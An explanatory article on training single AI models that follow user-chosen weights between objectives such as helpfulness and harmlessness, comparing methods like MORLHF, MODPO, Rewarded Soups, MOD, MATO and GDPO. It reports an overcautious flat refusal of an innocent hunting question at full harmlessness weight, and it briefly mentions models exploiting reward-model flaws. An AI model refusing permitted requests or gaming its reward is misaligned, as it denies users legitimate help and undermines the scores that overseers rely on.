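# Training one AI model to follow user-chosen trade-offs between objectives

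## What a preference-conditioned model is

A preference-conditioned model is a single AI model that takes a request and a set of numbers specifying how much each of several qualities should matter in the response. Changing the numbers changes the model's behaviour without further training. The qualities usually conflict. For example, a chatbot can often be more helpful by answering a risky question in full but safer by declining it, and people disagree about how to balance the two. Most recent work concerns language models, but the idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

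Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, give an example from a model they trained with the MAESTRO method, starting from Meta's open language model Llama-2-7B. The prompt is "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks, geese, turkeys and rabbits, adds elk, moose and bear for the more ambitious, and calls hunting an exciting way to spend time outdoors. With the weight split evenly between helpfulness and harmlessness, it gives a similar list but adds that the user should check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question." The model's parameters are the same in all three cases, and only the text before the question changes. That text states the weights in the form "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and briefly describes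 the two qualities.

### Objectives, reward models and weights

Helpfulness and harmlessness are the *objectives* here, the qualities that training is meant to instil. Each objective has its own numerical reward. For language models, the reward usually comes from a *reward model*, a second model used only to score responses on that objective.

Reward models mostly learn from human comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, describes the standard method. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers then fitted the reward model so that the difference between two responses' scores equals the log odds that a labeler prefers the first response to the second. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so the zero point is arbitrary. A response that scores one point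 higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons, and two responses with equal scores should each win half.

In practice, an objective means whatever its scorer rewards. Lee and colleagues score helpfulness and harmlessness with two small reward models, trained on the helpful and harmless halves of a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic. For humour, in other experiments, they use the output of a classifier that separates humorous text from other text, so a user's request for 70% humour applies to that classifier's score. They say the result favours brief, casual replies over long expository ones.

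*Preference weights* are non-negative numbers, one for each objective, that sum to 1. A *weighted sum* (called linear scalarization in the literature) combines the rewards into a single score by multiplying each one by its weight and adding the results. The scores in this table are invented, but they show how a weighted sum could produce the pattern in the hunting example.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum at 100% helpful | Sum at 50/50 | Sum at 100% harmless |
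|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain list of animals | 3 | 0 | **3** | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2. List with legal advice | 2 | 2 | 2 | **2** | 2 |
| 3. Refusal | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | **3** |
| 4. Vague reply that names no animals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best answer changes in steps, from 1 to 2 to 3, as the weight on helpfulness shifts. Answer 2 has the highest sum whenever that weight is between one third and two thirds, so going from 40% to 60% should change nothing. If a question has only a few sensible answers, even a model that follows its weights perfectly will give the same answer when the weights change slightly.

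### The Pareto front

Answer 4 never wins, because answer 2 is better on both objectives. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) defines one option as *dominating* another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The options that nothing dominates make up the *Pareto front*. In the table these are answers 1, 2 and 3, where you can only gain on one objective by losing on the other. Researchers usually draw the front with average scores over many prompts, so each point stands for a whole model, or for one model under one setting of the weights. They hope that a single preference-conditioned model can reach every useful point on the front, although a weighted sum cannot pick out points where the front bends inward.

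At either end of the range, one objective has zero weight. Lee and colleagues point out that it may then be possible to improve that objective without making the other worse, but the improvement doesn't change the weighted sum. Suppose the hunting example had a fifth answer, a pointer to a hunter-safety course, with a harmlessness of 3 and a helpfulness of 1. It would dominate the refusal, yet the two would tie at 100% harmless. At that setting, being helpful as well added nothing to the score, which is probably part of the reason a fairly innocent question about hunting got a flat refusal.

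### How ordinary training settles on one weighting

The usual way to train a language model on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they generate responses with the language model, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

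The last step needs a brake. A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a language model that chases its score hard enough will find responses that score well and read badly. So developers subtract a *KL penalty* (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), which grows as the model drifts from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

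Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started from. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, averaged over $\pi$'s own responses. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lee and colleagues use 0.2, so a response that has become twice as probable loses about 0.14 points of reward. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training models to reason at length, drops the penalty on the grounds that such models have to move far from their starting point.

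That formula has only one reward $r$, so developers who care about several objectives commonly add up the rewards with weights they choose. In the Google paper *Conditioned Language Policy*, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) note that finding good weights often takes several expensive training runs, and that afterwards both the reward and the strength of the KL penalty are fixed. Weighted rewards were still common practice when Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied training with several rewards in the NVIDIA paper *GDPO*. They warn that if one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it whatever the weights are, a problem that applies to users' weights as much as to developers'.

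A developer can also fix the balance without setting explicit weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model for which the company DeepSeek built two reward models, one for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of responses and one for safety from 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. Each general query in training belonged to either the helpfulness or the safety dataset, and only the matching reward model scored the response. The trade-off therefore depends on how DeepSeek sorted its queries, and users cannot adjust it.

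OpenAI's researchers reported in 2022 that they had put helpfulness first during training but asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, since that was what they really cared about. Their labelers, about 40 contractors, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* concludes that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, and suggests training models that developers can condition on the preferences of particular groups. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) cites a growing body of work arguing that a single aggregate preference is not enough when users disagree systematically.

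Preference weights address part of that complaint. Two users can choose how much helpfulness should count against harmlessness, but they can't change what counts as helpful, because both get the same helpfulness reward model, which reflects its labelers' tastes.

### The training goal

A preference-conditioned model replaces the single fixed weighting with a whole range of them. In the form that Lee and colleagues give as the standard choice, the goal is

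$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,w)}\Big[\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, r_m(x,y)\Big]$$

The sum in brackets is the weighted sum from the table, where $M$ is the number of objectives, $r_m(x,y)$ is the reward that response $y$ to prompt $x$ earns on objective $m$, and $w_m$ is the weight on that objective. The model $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$ and draws its response from the distribution $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,w)$, which depends on both the prompt and the weights. Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The inner one is over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and the model's responses to them, and the outer one is over weightings $w$, which the trainer draws at random from a distribution $p$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the overall average as high as possible.

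Implementations usually subtract the KL penalty as before. Wang and colleagues also let the user set the penalty's strength, so their model takes one more number as input, for how close it should stay to the original model.

The weights $w$ occur twice in the formula, as an input to the model and as multipliers on the rewards. Because the multipliers affect which answer scores highest, a model can score higher by using the weights it is given, but the gain may be small. If the weight on helpfulness in the invented example is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a model that always picks the best answer for the stated weights averages 2.33, while one that ignores the weights and always gives answer 2 averages 2. The second model cannot be adjusted, yet it gets six sevenths of the attainable score. De las Heras Molins and colleagues deliberately train an agent of this kind by leaving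 the weights out of its input, and use it as a baseline that users cannot adjust.

The choice of $p$ also matters a lot. If a weighting rarely comes up in training, the model can perform badly on it with little effect on the average. MAESTRO addresses this by continually shifting $p$ towards the weightings on which the current model performs worst.

### Where the idea came from

Well before chatbots existed, Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents whose weights vary over time. There are infinitely many weightings, but they reasoned that a small number of policies (rules for choosing actions) might cover them well, much as three answers cover every weighting in the table. When the weights changed, their agent chose the policy with the highest weighted sum under the new weights from a store of policies, and continued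 learning from there. The method worked in two test domains, network routing and a version of Buridan's ass, the fable of a donkey that starves between two equally good meals.

That was a library of policies, each for its own part of the range. Methods that train one function to take the weights as input came a little later, and Lee and colleagues trace them to work by Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli in 2011. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) used a deep neural network that learns from raw images. Given the current weights, this "conditioned network" predicts a separate future return on each objective for every possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum. To keep the network from forgetting old priorities, Abels and colleagues trained it on each stored experience twice, once with the current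 weights and once with weights drawn at random from those used earlier.

Their test was a game called Minecart, in which a cart digs two kinds of ore, sells them at a base and burns fuel on the way. The weights act as the current prices of the ores and fuel. In the default version, the possible weightings fall into seven regions, each with a different best policy. For example, when fuel is expensive enough, the cart should not mine at all. Of the methods they compared, only the conditioned network both adapted quickly to rare, abrupt price changes and reached the best policies when prices changed regularly.

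Researchers in image processing developed a similar method. In their field, training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how bad an output is, and the loss is often a weighted sum as well. An image compressor, for example, has to trade file size against picture quality, and researchers usually trained a separate network for each trade-off. In *You Only Train Once*, Dosovitskiy and Djolonga replaced these with one network. Each training example comes with randomly drawn coefficients, which are given to the network as input and also used to calculate the loss (Dosovitskiy 2020, *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training*). At test time, the user changes the input coefficients to get smaller files or sharper pictures. With rewards in place of losses, this is nearly the formula above. Dosovitskiy and Djolonga claim only that the network can match losses from the distribution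 it trained on, so the method isn't guaranteed to work for coefficients outside that range.

Wang and colleagues applied the same kind of training to language models that summarise text. A program can count the ore and fuel in Minecart, but two of the three summarisation rewards, for factuality and overall quality, came from learned models. The third came from a formula that measures similarity to a reference summary.

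## Deciding between one model and several

A developer who wants an adjustable balance between objectives can train one preference-conditioned model, train a separate model for every weighting, or train a *specialist* for each objective and combine the specialists afterwards. A fourth option, which needs no further training, is to state the weighting in an existing model's prompt. These options need different numbers of training runs and stored models, and some need more computation for every answer. They also differ in quality, mostly at weightings between the extremes.

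### One model for each weighting

The most direct method is multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF). The developer fixes the weights, runs ordinary RLHF on the weighted sum of the rewards, and repeats this for each weighting. In theory, no other method can do better, because no model can score higher on a weighting than one that has reached the optimum for it. Lee and colleagues therefore compare other methods against it. The drawback is that the number of training runs grows quickly with the number of objectives. If weights change in steps of 10 percentage points, two objectives require 11 runs, three require 66, and five require 1,001.

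Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, made each run cheaper. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), relies on the fact that the KL-penalised training goal has an exact solution. For a reward $r$, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. You can also read the formula backwards: any model is optimal for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, give or take a constant that depends only on the prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), an earlier method for a single objective, uses this to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as a response's score and adjusts the language model until differences in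 that score predict which of two responses labelers preferred.

MODPO does the same for a weighted sum. Suppose labelers have compared responses $y$ and $y'$ on objective 2, and a reward model $r_1$ already exists for objective 1. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two responses in $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Training then fits

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y')=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\Delta-w_1\,[\,r_1(x,y)-r_1(x,y')\,]}{w_2}\right)$$

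to the labelers' choices, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. The term $\beta\Delta$ stands for the difference in the whole weighted sum. Subtracting objective 1's share and dividing by $w_2$ leaves the difference on objective 2, and the labelers' choices are evidence about exactly that.

Training one model with MODPO took 4.0 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on a safety task, compared with 13.8 for MORLHF. On a long-form question-answering task, it took 9.4 hours, compared with 34.0. In a controlled version of the safety task, MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good as MORLHF's overall, although MORLHF did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can easily score well on it by refusing to answer. But MODPO still needs a separate training run for every weighting, so the six weightings that Zhou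 and colleagues used for the safety task would take about 24 GPU hours, compared with 83 for MORLHF.

### Merging specialists

*Rewarded soups* (2023) proposes averaging models after training, which cuts the number of runs to the number of objectives. The developer trains one specialist per objective, all from the same starting model, and then averages their parameters in proportion to the user's weights:

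$$\theta(w)=\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\theta_m$$

For a user who wants 70% helpfulness, every parameter is 0.7 times its value in the helpful specialist plus 0.3 times its value in the harmless one. The result is one model of ordinary size, so generating an answer takes no more computation than usual.

This result is a little surprising, since averaging two unrelated neural networks usually produces one that performs poorly. Wang and colleagues attribute the success to *linear mode connectivity*, the finding that networks fine-tuned from the same start often still perform well at points on the straight line between them. However, a model on that line can perform well without being the best one for the objective weights the user chose.

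Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show the gap with a model that has only two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and these two rewards:

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

The specialist for $r_1$ sits at $(1, 1)$ and the specialist for $r_2$ at $(3, -1)$. With equal weights, their average is $(2, 0)$, but the best point is $(2, -0.6)$. The two differ because $r_2$ falls off four times as fast as $r_1$ when $y$ moves away from each reward's ideal value. The best point is therefore closer to the ideal $y$ for $r_2$, but averaging doesn't account for how steep the rewards are. If both rewards fell off at the same rate, averaging would give the best point.

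The proposed remedy is to train each model on a mixture of the rewards before merging the models. In the example, one model trains on 40% $r_1$ and 60% $r_2$, and the other trains on 60% $r_1$ and 40% $r_2$.

| Model at equal weights | $x$ | $y$ | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 2 | −0.60 | −2.60 |
| Average of two specialists | 2 | 0 | −3.50 |
| Average of two models trained on mixtures | 2 | −0.58 | −2.60 |

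The merging proportions then have to account for each model being trained on a mixture of objectives. Suppose each model gets 70% of its training reward from its main objective and 30% from the other. A user who wants only the first objective needs 1.75 parts of the first model and −0.75 parts of the second, since 1.75 × 70% − 0.75 × 30% is 100%, and the second objective cancels out. So the method has to extrapolate beyond the models it trained to serve users who want only one objective.

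Bone Soups also requires choosing the share, set at 70% here. A share near 50% produces models so similar that mixing them changes little, while a share of 100% is the same as Rewarded Soups. Xie and colleagues choose the share using short trial runs. Lee and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to this choice, although at 70% Bone Soups performed about as well as their own single model, MAESTRO, when trading humour against helpfulness.

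### Mixing specialists' predictions

Specialists can also be kept separate and combined only as the answer is written. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called multi-objective decoding (MOD). At each step, MOD runs all the specialists on the text so far, raises each one's probability for a token to the power of the weight of that specialist's objective, multiplies the results, and writes the token with the highest product.

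The exact solution above explains why this particular rule makes sense. Taking logarithms, a perfect specialist for objective $m$ satisfies

$$\log\pi_m(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r_m(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z_m(x)$$

Now multiply each specialist's equation by its weight and add them up. Because the weights sum to 1, the starting model appears once:

$$\sum_m w_m\log\pi_m(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_m w_m r_m(x,y)-\text{constant}$$

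Apart from the constant, the right-hand side is the logarithm of the best model for the weighted sum. Perfect specialists that share a starting model and a penalty strength can therefore be combined to give the best model for any weighting in between, without further training. However, Shi and colleagues prove that under a KL penalty, averaging the specialists' parameters can fail to produce this model, however the average is weighted.

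MOD is an approximation because it works token by token, while the equation holds for whole responses. A specialist's probability for the next token reflects how that specialist would finish the response, but the mixture will finish it.

The approximation seems to do little harm in practice. Shi and colleagues found that MOD, using specialists trained from Llama-2-7B, gave better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups for every pair of objectives among helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With all three weighted equally, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher. It also generally did better than MORLHF at summarising Reddit posts, but it did worse than MORLHF at balancing harmlessness against humour and slightly worse than MODPO on a safety task.

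The specialists can differ in size and architecture but must share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). This makes MOD useful for combining existing models. Shi and colleagues combined three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, aimed at safety, coding and general user preference. Their best combination nearly eliminated toxic output on a standard test and improved three other benchmark scores by 7.9% to 33.3%.

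### A best answer that no specialist gives

Mixing two specialist models works poorly when the best compromise is an output that neither would produce. Wang and colleagues give a minimal example with one prompt and three possible outputs.

| Output | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Weighted sum, with weight $w$ on reward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | $w$ |
| B | 0 | 1 | $1-w$ |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

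Output C scores 0.75 whatever the weights are. It beats A when $w$ is below 0.75 and beats B when $w$ is above 0.25, so it is the best output for half the range. At equal weights, A and B each score 0.5. But a specialist trained only on reward 1 always produces A, and one trained only on reward 2 always produces B. In the hunting example, the list of animals with legal advice is an answer like C.

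Multiplying these specialists' probabilities fails because every product is zero. The second specialist gives A a probability of zero, the first gives B zero, and both give C zero. Wang and colleagues found that Rewarded Soups also failed to find the best policy on this problem. Their own model, which is trained on intermediate weightings and so is rewarded for producing C, found it.

The proof that mixing is exact relies on a KL penalty, which this example lacks. With the penalty, every output that the starting model could produce keeps some probability. Suppose the starting model gives all three outputs equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.1. A perfect specialist then produces C about 7.6% of the time. Mixing the two specialists equally raises C to 86%, exactly matching the best model for equal weights. This happens because mixing multiplies the specialists' probabilities, and each specialist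 gives C a much higher probability than it gives the other specialist's most likely output.

The example therefore shows what can happen when the penalty is very weak. In their summarisation experiments, Wang and colleagues used a penalty equivalent to a $\beta$ of about 0.01, with rewards scaled roughly from 0 to 1. At that strength, a perfect specialist in the toy problem would produce C about twice in every 100 billion answers. Mixing would still work in theory, but only if both specialists had learned that tiny probability accurately, and training by trial and error would almost never sample C.

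Wang and colleagues also prove a bound for imperfect specialists. If each specialist falls short of its own optimum by at most $\varepsilon$, the mixture falls short by at most $\varepsilon$ times a factor that depends on how much the specialists overlap. This factor grows with the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two specialists give to the same output, and as the rarest output becomes rarer. If one specialist never produces an output that the other does, the factor can be infinite. Mixing is therefore safest with specialists that have stayed close to their common starting point. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that real specialists often overlap enough.

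### What the options cost

Lee and colleagues measured training compute on a single task, balancing harmlessness against helpfulness with Llama-2-7B on an A100, a common data-centre GPU. Alongside these measurements, the table lists how many models each option has to keep and run.

| Option | Training runs | Models kept | Models run per token | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF, 11 weightings | 11 | 11 | 1 | 101.94 |
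| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 2 | 1 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 2, plus trial runs | 2 | 1 | at least 18.78 |
| MOD | 2 | 2 | 2 | not measured |
| MAESTRO (one conditioned model) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8.95 |
| Prompting an untrained model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Total training time depended mostly on the number of runs. MORLHF and Rewarded Soups both took about 9.3 hours per run, and MAESTRO's only run took 8.95. In this test, an adjustable model took about as long to train as a model with one fixed balance. For three objectives, with their weights varied in steps of 10 percentage points, MORLHF would need about 610 hours at the same rate.

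However, training a single model doesn't always take less time than training several. Lee and colleagues also trained two other conditioned models, Rewards-in-Context and Panacea, which took 20.12 and 20.37 hours, longer than a pair of specialists. Both use extra stages or extra passes over the data.

In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) counted training runs and *completions*, the responses that a model generates during training. Each run or training stage used 32,000 completions. Their conditioned model, LambdaMix, adds one low-rank adapter (a small set of extra trainable parameters) per objective to a frozen language model. LambdaMix took one run, so it used 32,000 completions in total. Merging two specialists took two runs and 64,000 completions, and a set of five specialists at fixed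 weightings took five runs and 160,000. Another method, which trains experts and a router to choose among them, took three stages and 96,000.

Storage matters much less when the models are adapters. For Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about 9 billion parameters, the five specialists add 33.1 million parameters in total, less than half a percent of the base model. LambdaMix adds 13.2 million, the same as two merged specialists. The distinction between one model and several is also not always clear. Wang and colleagues' single model, in the version with the most adjustable parameters, holds a full copy of the language model for each objective, as Rewarded Soups does, but its copies train together on the weightings that users will ask for.

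Training happens once, whereas MOD needs extra computation for every token. Wang and colleagues found that a similar method, which mixes the predictions of two models, took nearly twice as long as a single model. In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured 0.12 seconds per token for MOD and 0.05 for a single trained model. A service with heavy traffic would soon use more computation running MOD than it saved in training.

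Their training times were 143.77 hours for MORLHF, 131.43 for MOD and only 3.4 for Rewards-in-Context. These are quite different from Lee and colleagues' results, in which Rewards-in-Context took slightly longer than two specialists, and two specialists took less than a fifth as long as MORLHF. Training time depends heavily on the set-up, so the number of runs is a better guide for planning.

### Where specialists win

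The best evidence against a single model comes from Wang and colleagues themselves. They trained conditioned summarisation models on all three rewards at once and tested them at 13 weightings. When all the weight was on one reward, the specialist for that reward beat every conditioned model. At the weightings in between, the strongest conditioned model consistently beat the merged specialists.

They had expected the specialists to win at the extremes, where Rewarded Soups does no merging and uses a model trained for that one reward, but the training budgets make the win more striking. Every method got 30,000 training steps in total, so each specialist had 10,000. The conditioned models trained for three times as long as any one specialist and still did worse on that specialist's reward, presumably because they had to spread those steps over the whole range of trade-offs.

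The conditioned model's advantage at intermediate weightings was modest. In a separate test with two rewards, Wang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare summaries of 2,000 news articles at weightings of 80/20 and 20/80. Two versions of their conditioned model won more often than Rewarded Soups, by 4.9 and 9.5 percentage points. A third version, with per-objective parameters only in the last layer, lost by 3.1 points, so a poorly designed conditioned model can do worse than merging.

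More recent conditioned models have sometimes beaten separately trained ones. Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO matched or exceeded MORLHF with a tenth of its training. Using Qwen3.5-9B, Karouzos and Aletras compared LambdaMix with ten specialist models, trained with two methods at five weightings each. At equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, higher on both than any of the ten. The better of the two specialists trained for equal weights scored 5.04 and 7.75.

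A separate model that had reached its optimum could not score lower than the single adjustable model on the weighted sum it was trained on. When it does, its training must have stopped short, or what it learned must have generalized poorly to new prompts. The comparisons therefore show what a given amount of ordinary training achieves, and a developer who tuned each specialist more carefully might get a different result.

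LambdaMix did not always beat the experts with a router, either. Karouzos and Aletras measured *hypervolume*, the area of score combinations that a method's results match or beat. On Olmo 3 7B, another open model, the routed experts had the higher hypervolume on both tasks tested. On one of these, maths problems with formatting instructions, they scored 0.558 and LambdaMix 0.529. On a third task, rewriting comments to hide personal details, the routed experts also beat standard LambdaMix on Qwen3.5-9B, by 0.429 to 0.386. LambdaMix overtook them, with 0.438, only after Karouzos and Aletras switched off one of its steps for putting rewards on a common scale.

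### Working without training

Modern language models follow written instructions well enough that a developer might skip training altogether and instead write a prompt that describes each objective and states its weight. This only requires a longer input. However, if a model hasn't been trained to follow such weights, changing them often barely changes its answers.

In May 2026, Luo and colleagues published MATO, a training-free method with finer control. It is related to MOD but uses a single model with different prompts in place of the specialists. At each token, MATO runs the model once without any stated preference, once with each objective's description (such as "use concise language"), and once with all the descriptions together, which makes four passes for two objectives. If adding a description makes a token more likely, MATO counts the token as serving that objective. The increase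 in log probability acts as a reward, so the method needs no reward model.

MATO then multiplies the prompted predictions together, as MOD does, but it changes the weights as the response grows. An objective whose running total of reward is behind gains weight:

$$w_k^*\;\propto\; w_k\,\exp(-\hat R_k/\tau)$$

Here $w_k$ is the user's weight, $\hat R_k$ is the running total for objective $k$, and $\tau$ controls how far the weights may move. If a user asked for an even split and one objective is a full point ahead, then at the default $\tau=1$ its weight falls to about 27% and the other's rises to about 73%. This protects neglected objectives, but the weights are no longer quite the ones the user chose. Finally, MATO runs 80 small optimisation steps on the probabilities before drawing the token. The whole process takes 0.16 seconds per token, about three times as long as a single trained model.

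In the main test, each of 945 questions came with four preferences of equal weight, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, averaged 3.66 with no stated preferences, 4.19 with the preferences in the prompt, and 4.30 with MATO. Prompting alone produced most of the improvement. But the weights never varied, so the test did not measure whether a user can adjust the balance.

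A second test varied the weights between helpfulness and humour in steps of 20 points. The trained methods, MORLHF, Rewards-in-Context and MOD, produced smooth and evenly spread trade-offs but generally scored lower overall than the training-free methods. Plain prompting scored well, but its results were badly spread, so a user would have had little control. MATO had the best trade-offs of the training-free methods.

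The low scores of the trained methods are surprising, because the reward models that scored the answers were also used in training. Luo and colleagues suggest that the test prompts differed from the training prompts. They also say that trained models are more prone to exploiting flaws in the reward models, but that should raise scores, so it can't explain the low ones. Qwen3-8B may also have been a capable assistant already, and fine-tuning it on an older set of conversations may have made it somewhat worse. The Llama-2 and T5 models in most earlier comparisons were less capable to begin with, so fine-tuning could do less harm. The result is at least a reason to test a new trained model against a well-prompted version of the model it started from.

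### Which option fits which case

If a product offers only a handful of modes, separate models are reasonable. Xie and colleagues mention Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, which let users pick from named modes such as "More Balanced" and "More Creative". The developer can tune and test each mode separately, and using adapters keeps storage small. By Zhou and colleagues' figures, training three models with MODPO takes slightly less compute than training one with reinforcement learning.

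MOD suits a developer who already has a good specialist model for each objective, particularly if the models differ in size. It also suits one who expects to add objectives later and would rather train one new specialist than retrain everything. It needs the models' token probabilities, a shared tokenizer and enough memory to run all the models at once, and it works best when the specialists were trained with a reasonably strong KL penalty. If the specialists all come from the same starting model and speed matters, merging them gives the speed of a single model but loses some quality, so the intermediate trade-off settings should be checked.

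When objectives change from one request to the next, training isn't practical because nobody can fit a reward model for every new objective. Prompting is the obvious place to start. MATO is slower to answer, but it is worth using when users need finer control over the balance than a prompt allows.

A single conditioned model is a good fit when users want **many weightings of a few stable objectives**. It takes about one training run, answers at normal speed, and can learn compromises that no specialist would produce. It is most useful when most users want a mix of objectives. If many of them choose 100% of one objective, it may be worth keeping a specialist for that setting and using the conditioned model for the rest.

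## Defining what the user's weights ask for

A preference weight multiplies a reward, so its effect depends on that reward's units. Suppose helpfulness scores run from 0 to 10 and harmlessness scores from 0 to 1. With equal weights, raising helpfulness by one point, a tenth of its range, counts as much as raising harmlessness from its minimum to its maximum. A user who asks for an even balance therefore gets a model optimized mostly for helpfulness. Developers can put both rewards on the same scale, but "60% helpful, 40% harmless" can still mean different things. Depending on the method, the two numbers are rates for trading one reward against the other, target scores or shares, and the resulting answers can be very different.

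### Putting the rewards on a common scale

Reward models rarely share a scale, because nothing in their training makes their scores cover the same range. Some objectives use another kind of scorer, such as a humour classifier or a pass/fail formatting check. The table shows four invented responses to one prompt, for a user who puts 20% of the weight on reward 1 and 80% on reward 2.

| Response | Reward 1 (0 to 10) | Reward 2 (0 to 1) | Weighted sum, raw | Weighted sum, standardized |
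|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.2 | **1.76** | −0.70 |
| B | 6 | 0.4 | 1.52 | −0.23 |
| C | 4 | 0.6 | 1.28 | 0.23 |
| D | 2 | 0.8 | 1.04 | **0.70** |

A wins on the raw scores, although it is the worst of the four on the objective the user cares about most. D wins only when the weight on reward 2 passes 91%, so a user moving a slider would see no change over the first nine tenths of its range. The last column uses each reward converted into standard deviations above or below its average, and there D wins, as the user would expect.

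Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, already contains a step like this. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. With several rewards, developers commonly add them up and standardize only the total, which leaves the differences in scale between the rewards in place. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting symbolic music into programs, points out that a reward that varies a lot can dominate the total even when the other rewards have substantial weights.

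Liu and colleagues reversed the order in GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization. GDPO standardizes each reward separately and then applies the weights:

$$\tilde r_{m,i}=\frac{r_{m,i}-\mu_m}{\sigma_m},\qquad A_i=\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\tilde r_{m,i}$$

Here $r_{m,i}$ is the reward of response $i$ on objective $m$, and $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward within the group. A final step standardizes the totals $A_i$ over the whole batch of prompts, so that adding objectives doesn't make the updates larger.

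The new order also preserves information that GRPO discards. Suppose the model writes two responses, there are two pass/fail rewards, and one response fails both checks. GRPO gives the responses advantages of 0.71 and −0.71 whether the better one passes one check or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Under GDPO, the better response's advantage is 0.71 if it passes one check and 1.41 if it passes both (before the batch step).

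Liu and colleagues tested GDPO with fixed weights. In one task, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to call external tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, GDPO consistently scored higher than GRPO on both rewards. A version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation learned to call the tools equally well but never reliably learned the format. In a maths task that also rewarded short answers, GDPO raised accuracy on AIME, a competition for school students, by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another, and kept more answers short.

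After standardization, weights of 70/30 mean that a gain of one standard deviation on the first objective is worth a loss of 2.3 standard deviations on the second. GDPO calculates these standard deviations from the model's own responses to each prompt, so the trade-off between raw rewards varies from prompt to prompt and changes as the model learns. Karouzos and Aletras, whose LambdaMix uses the GDPO formula with the user's weights, note that such training need not maximize any fixed weighted sum of the raw rewards.

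### When standardizing helps

Karouzos and Aletras trained LambdaMix with and without the per-objective step. Both versions kept the final batch step, so the comparison isolates the effect of standardizing each reward. The table gives the hypervolume of each version's results, where higher is better.

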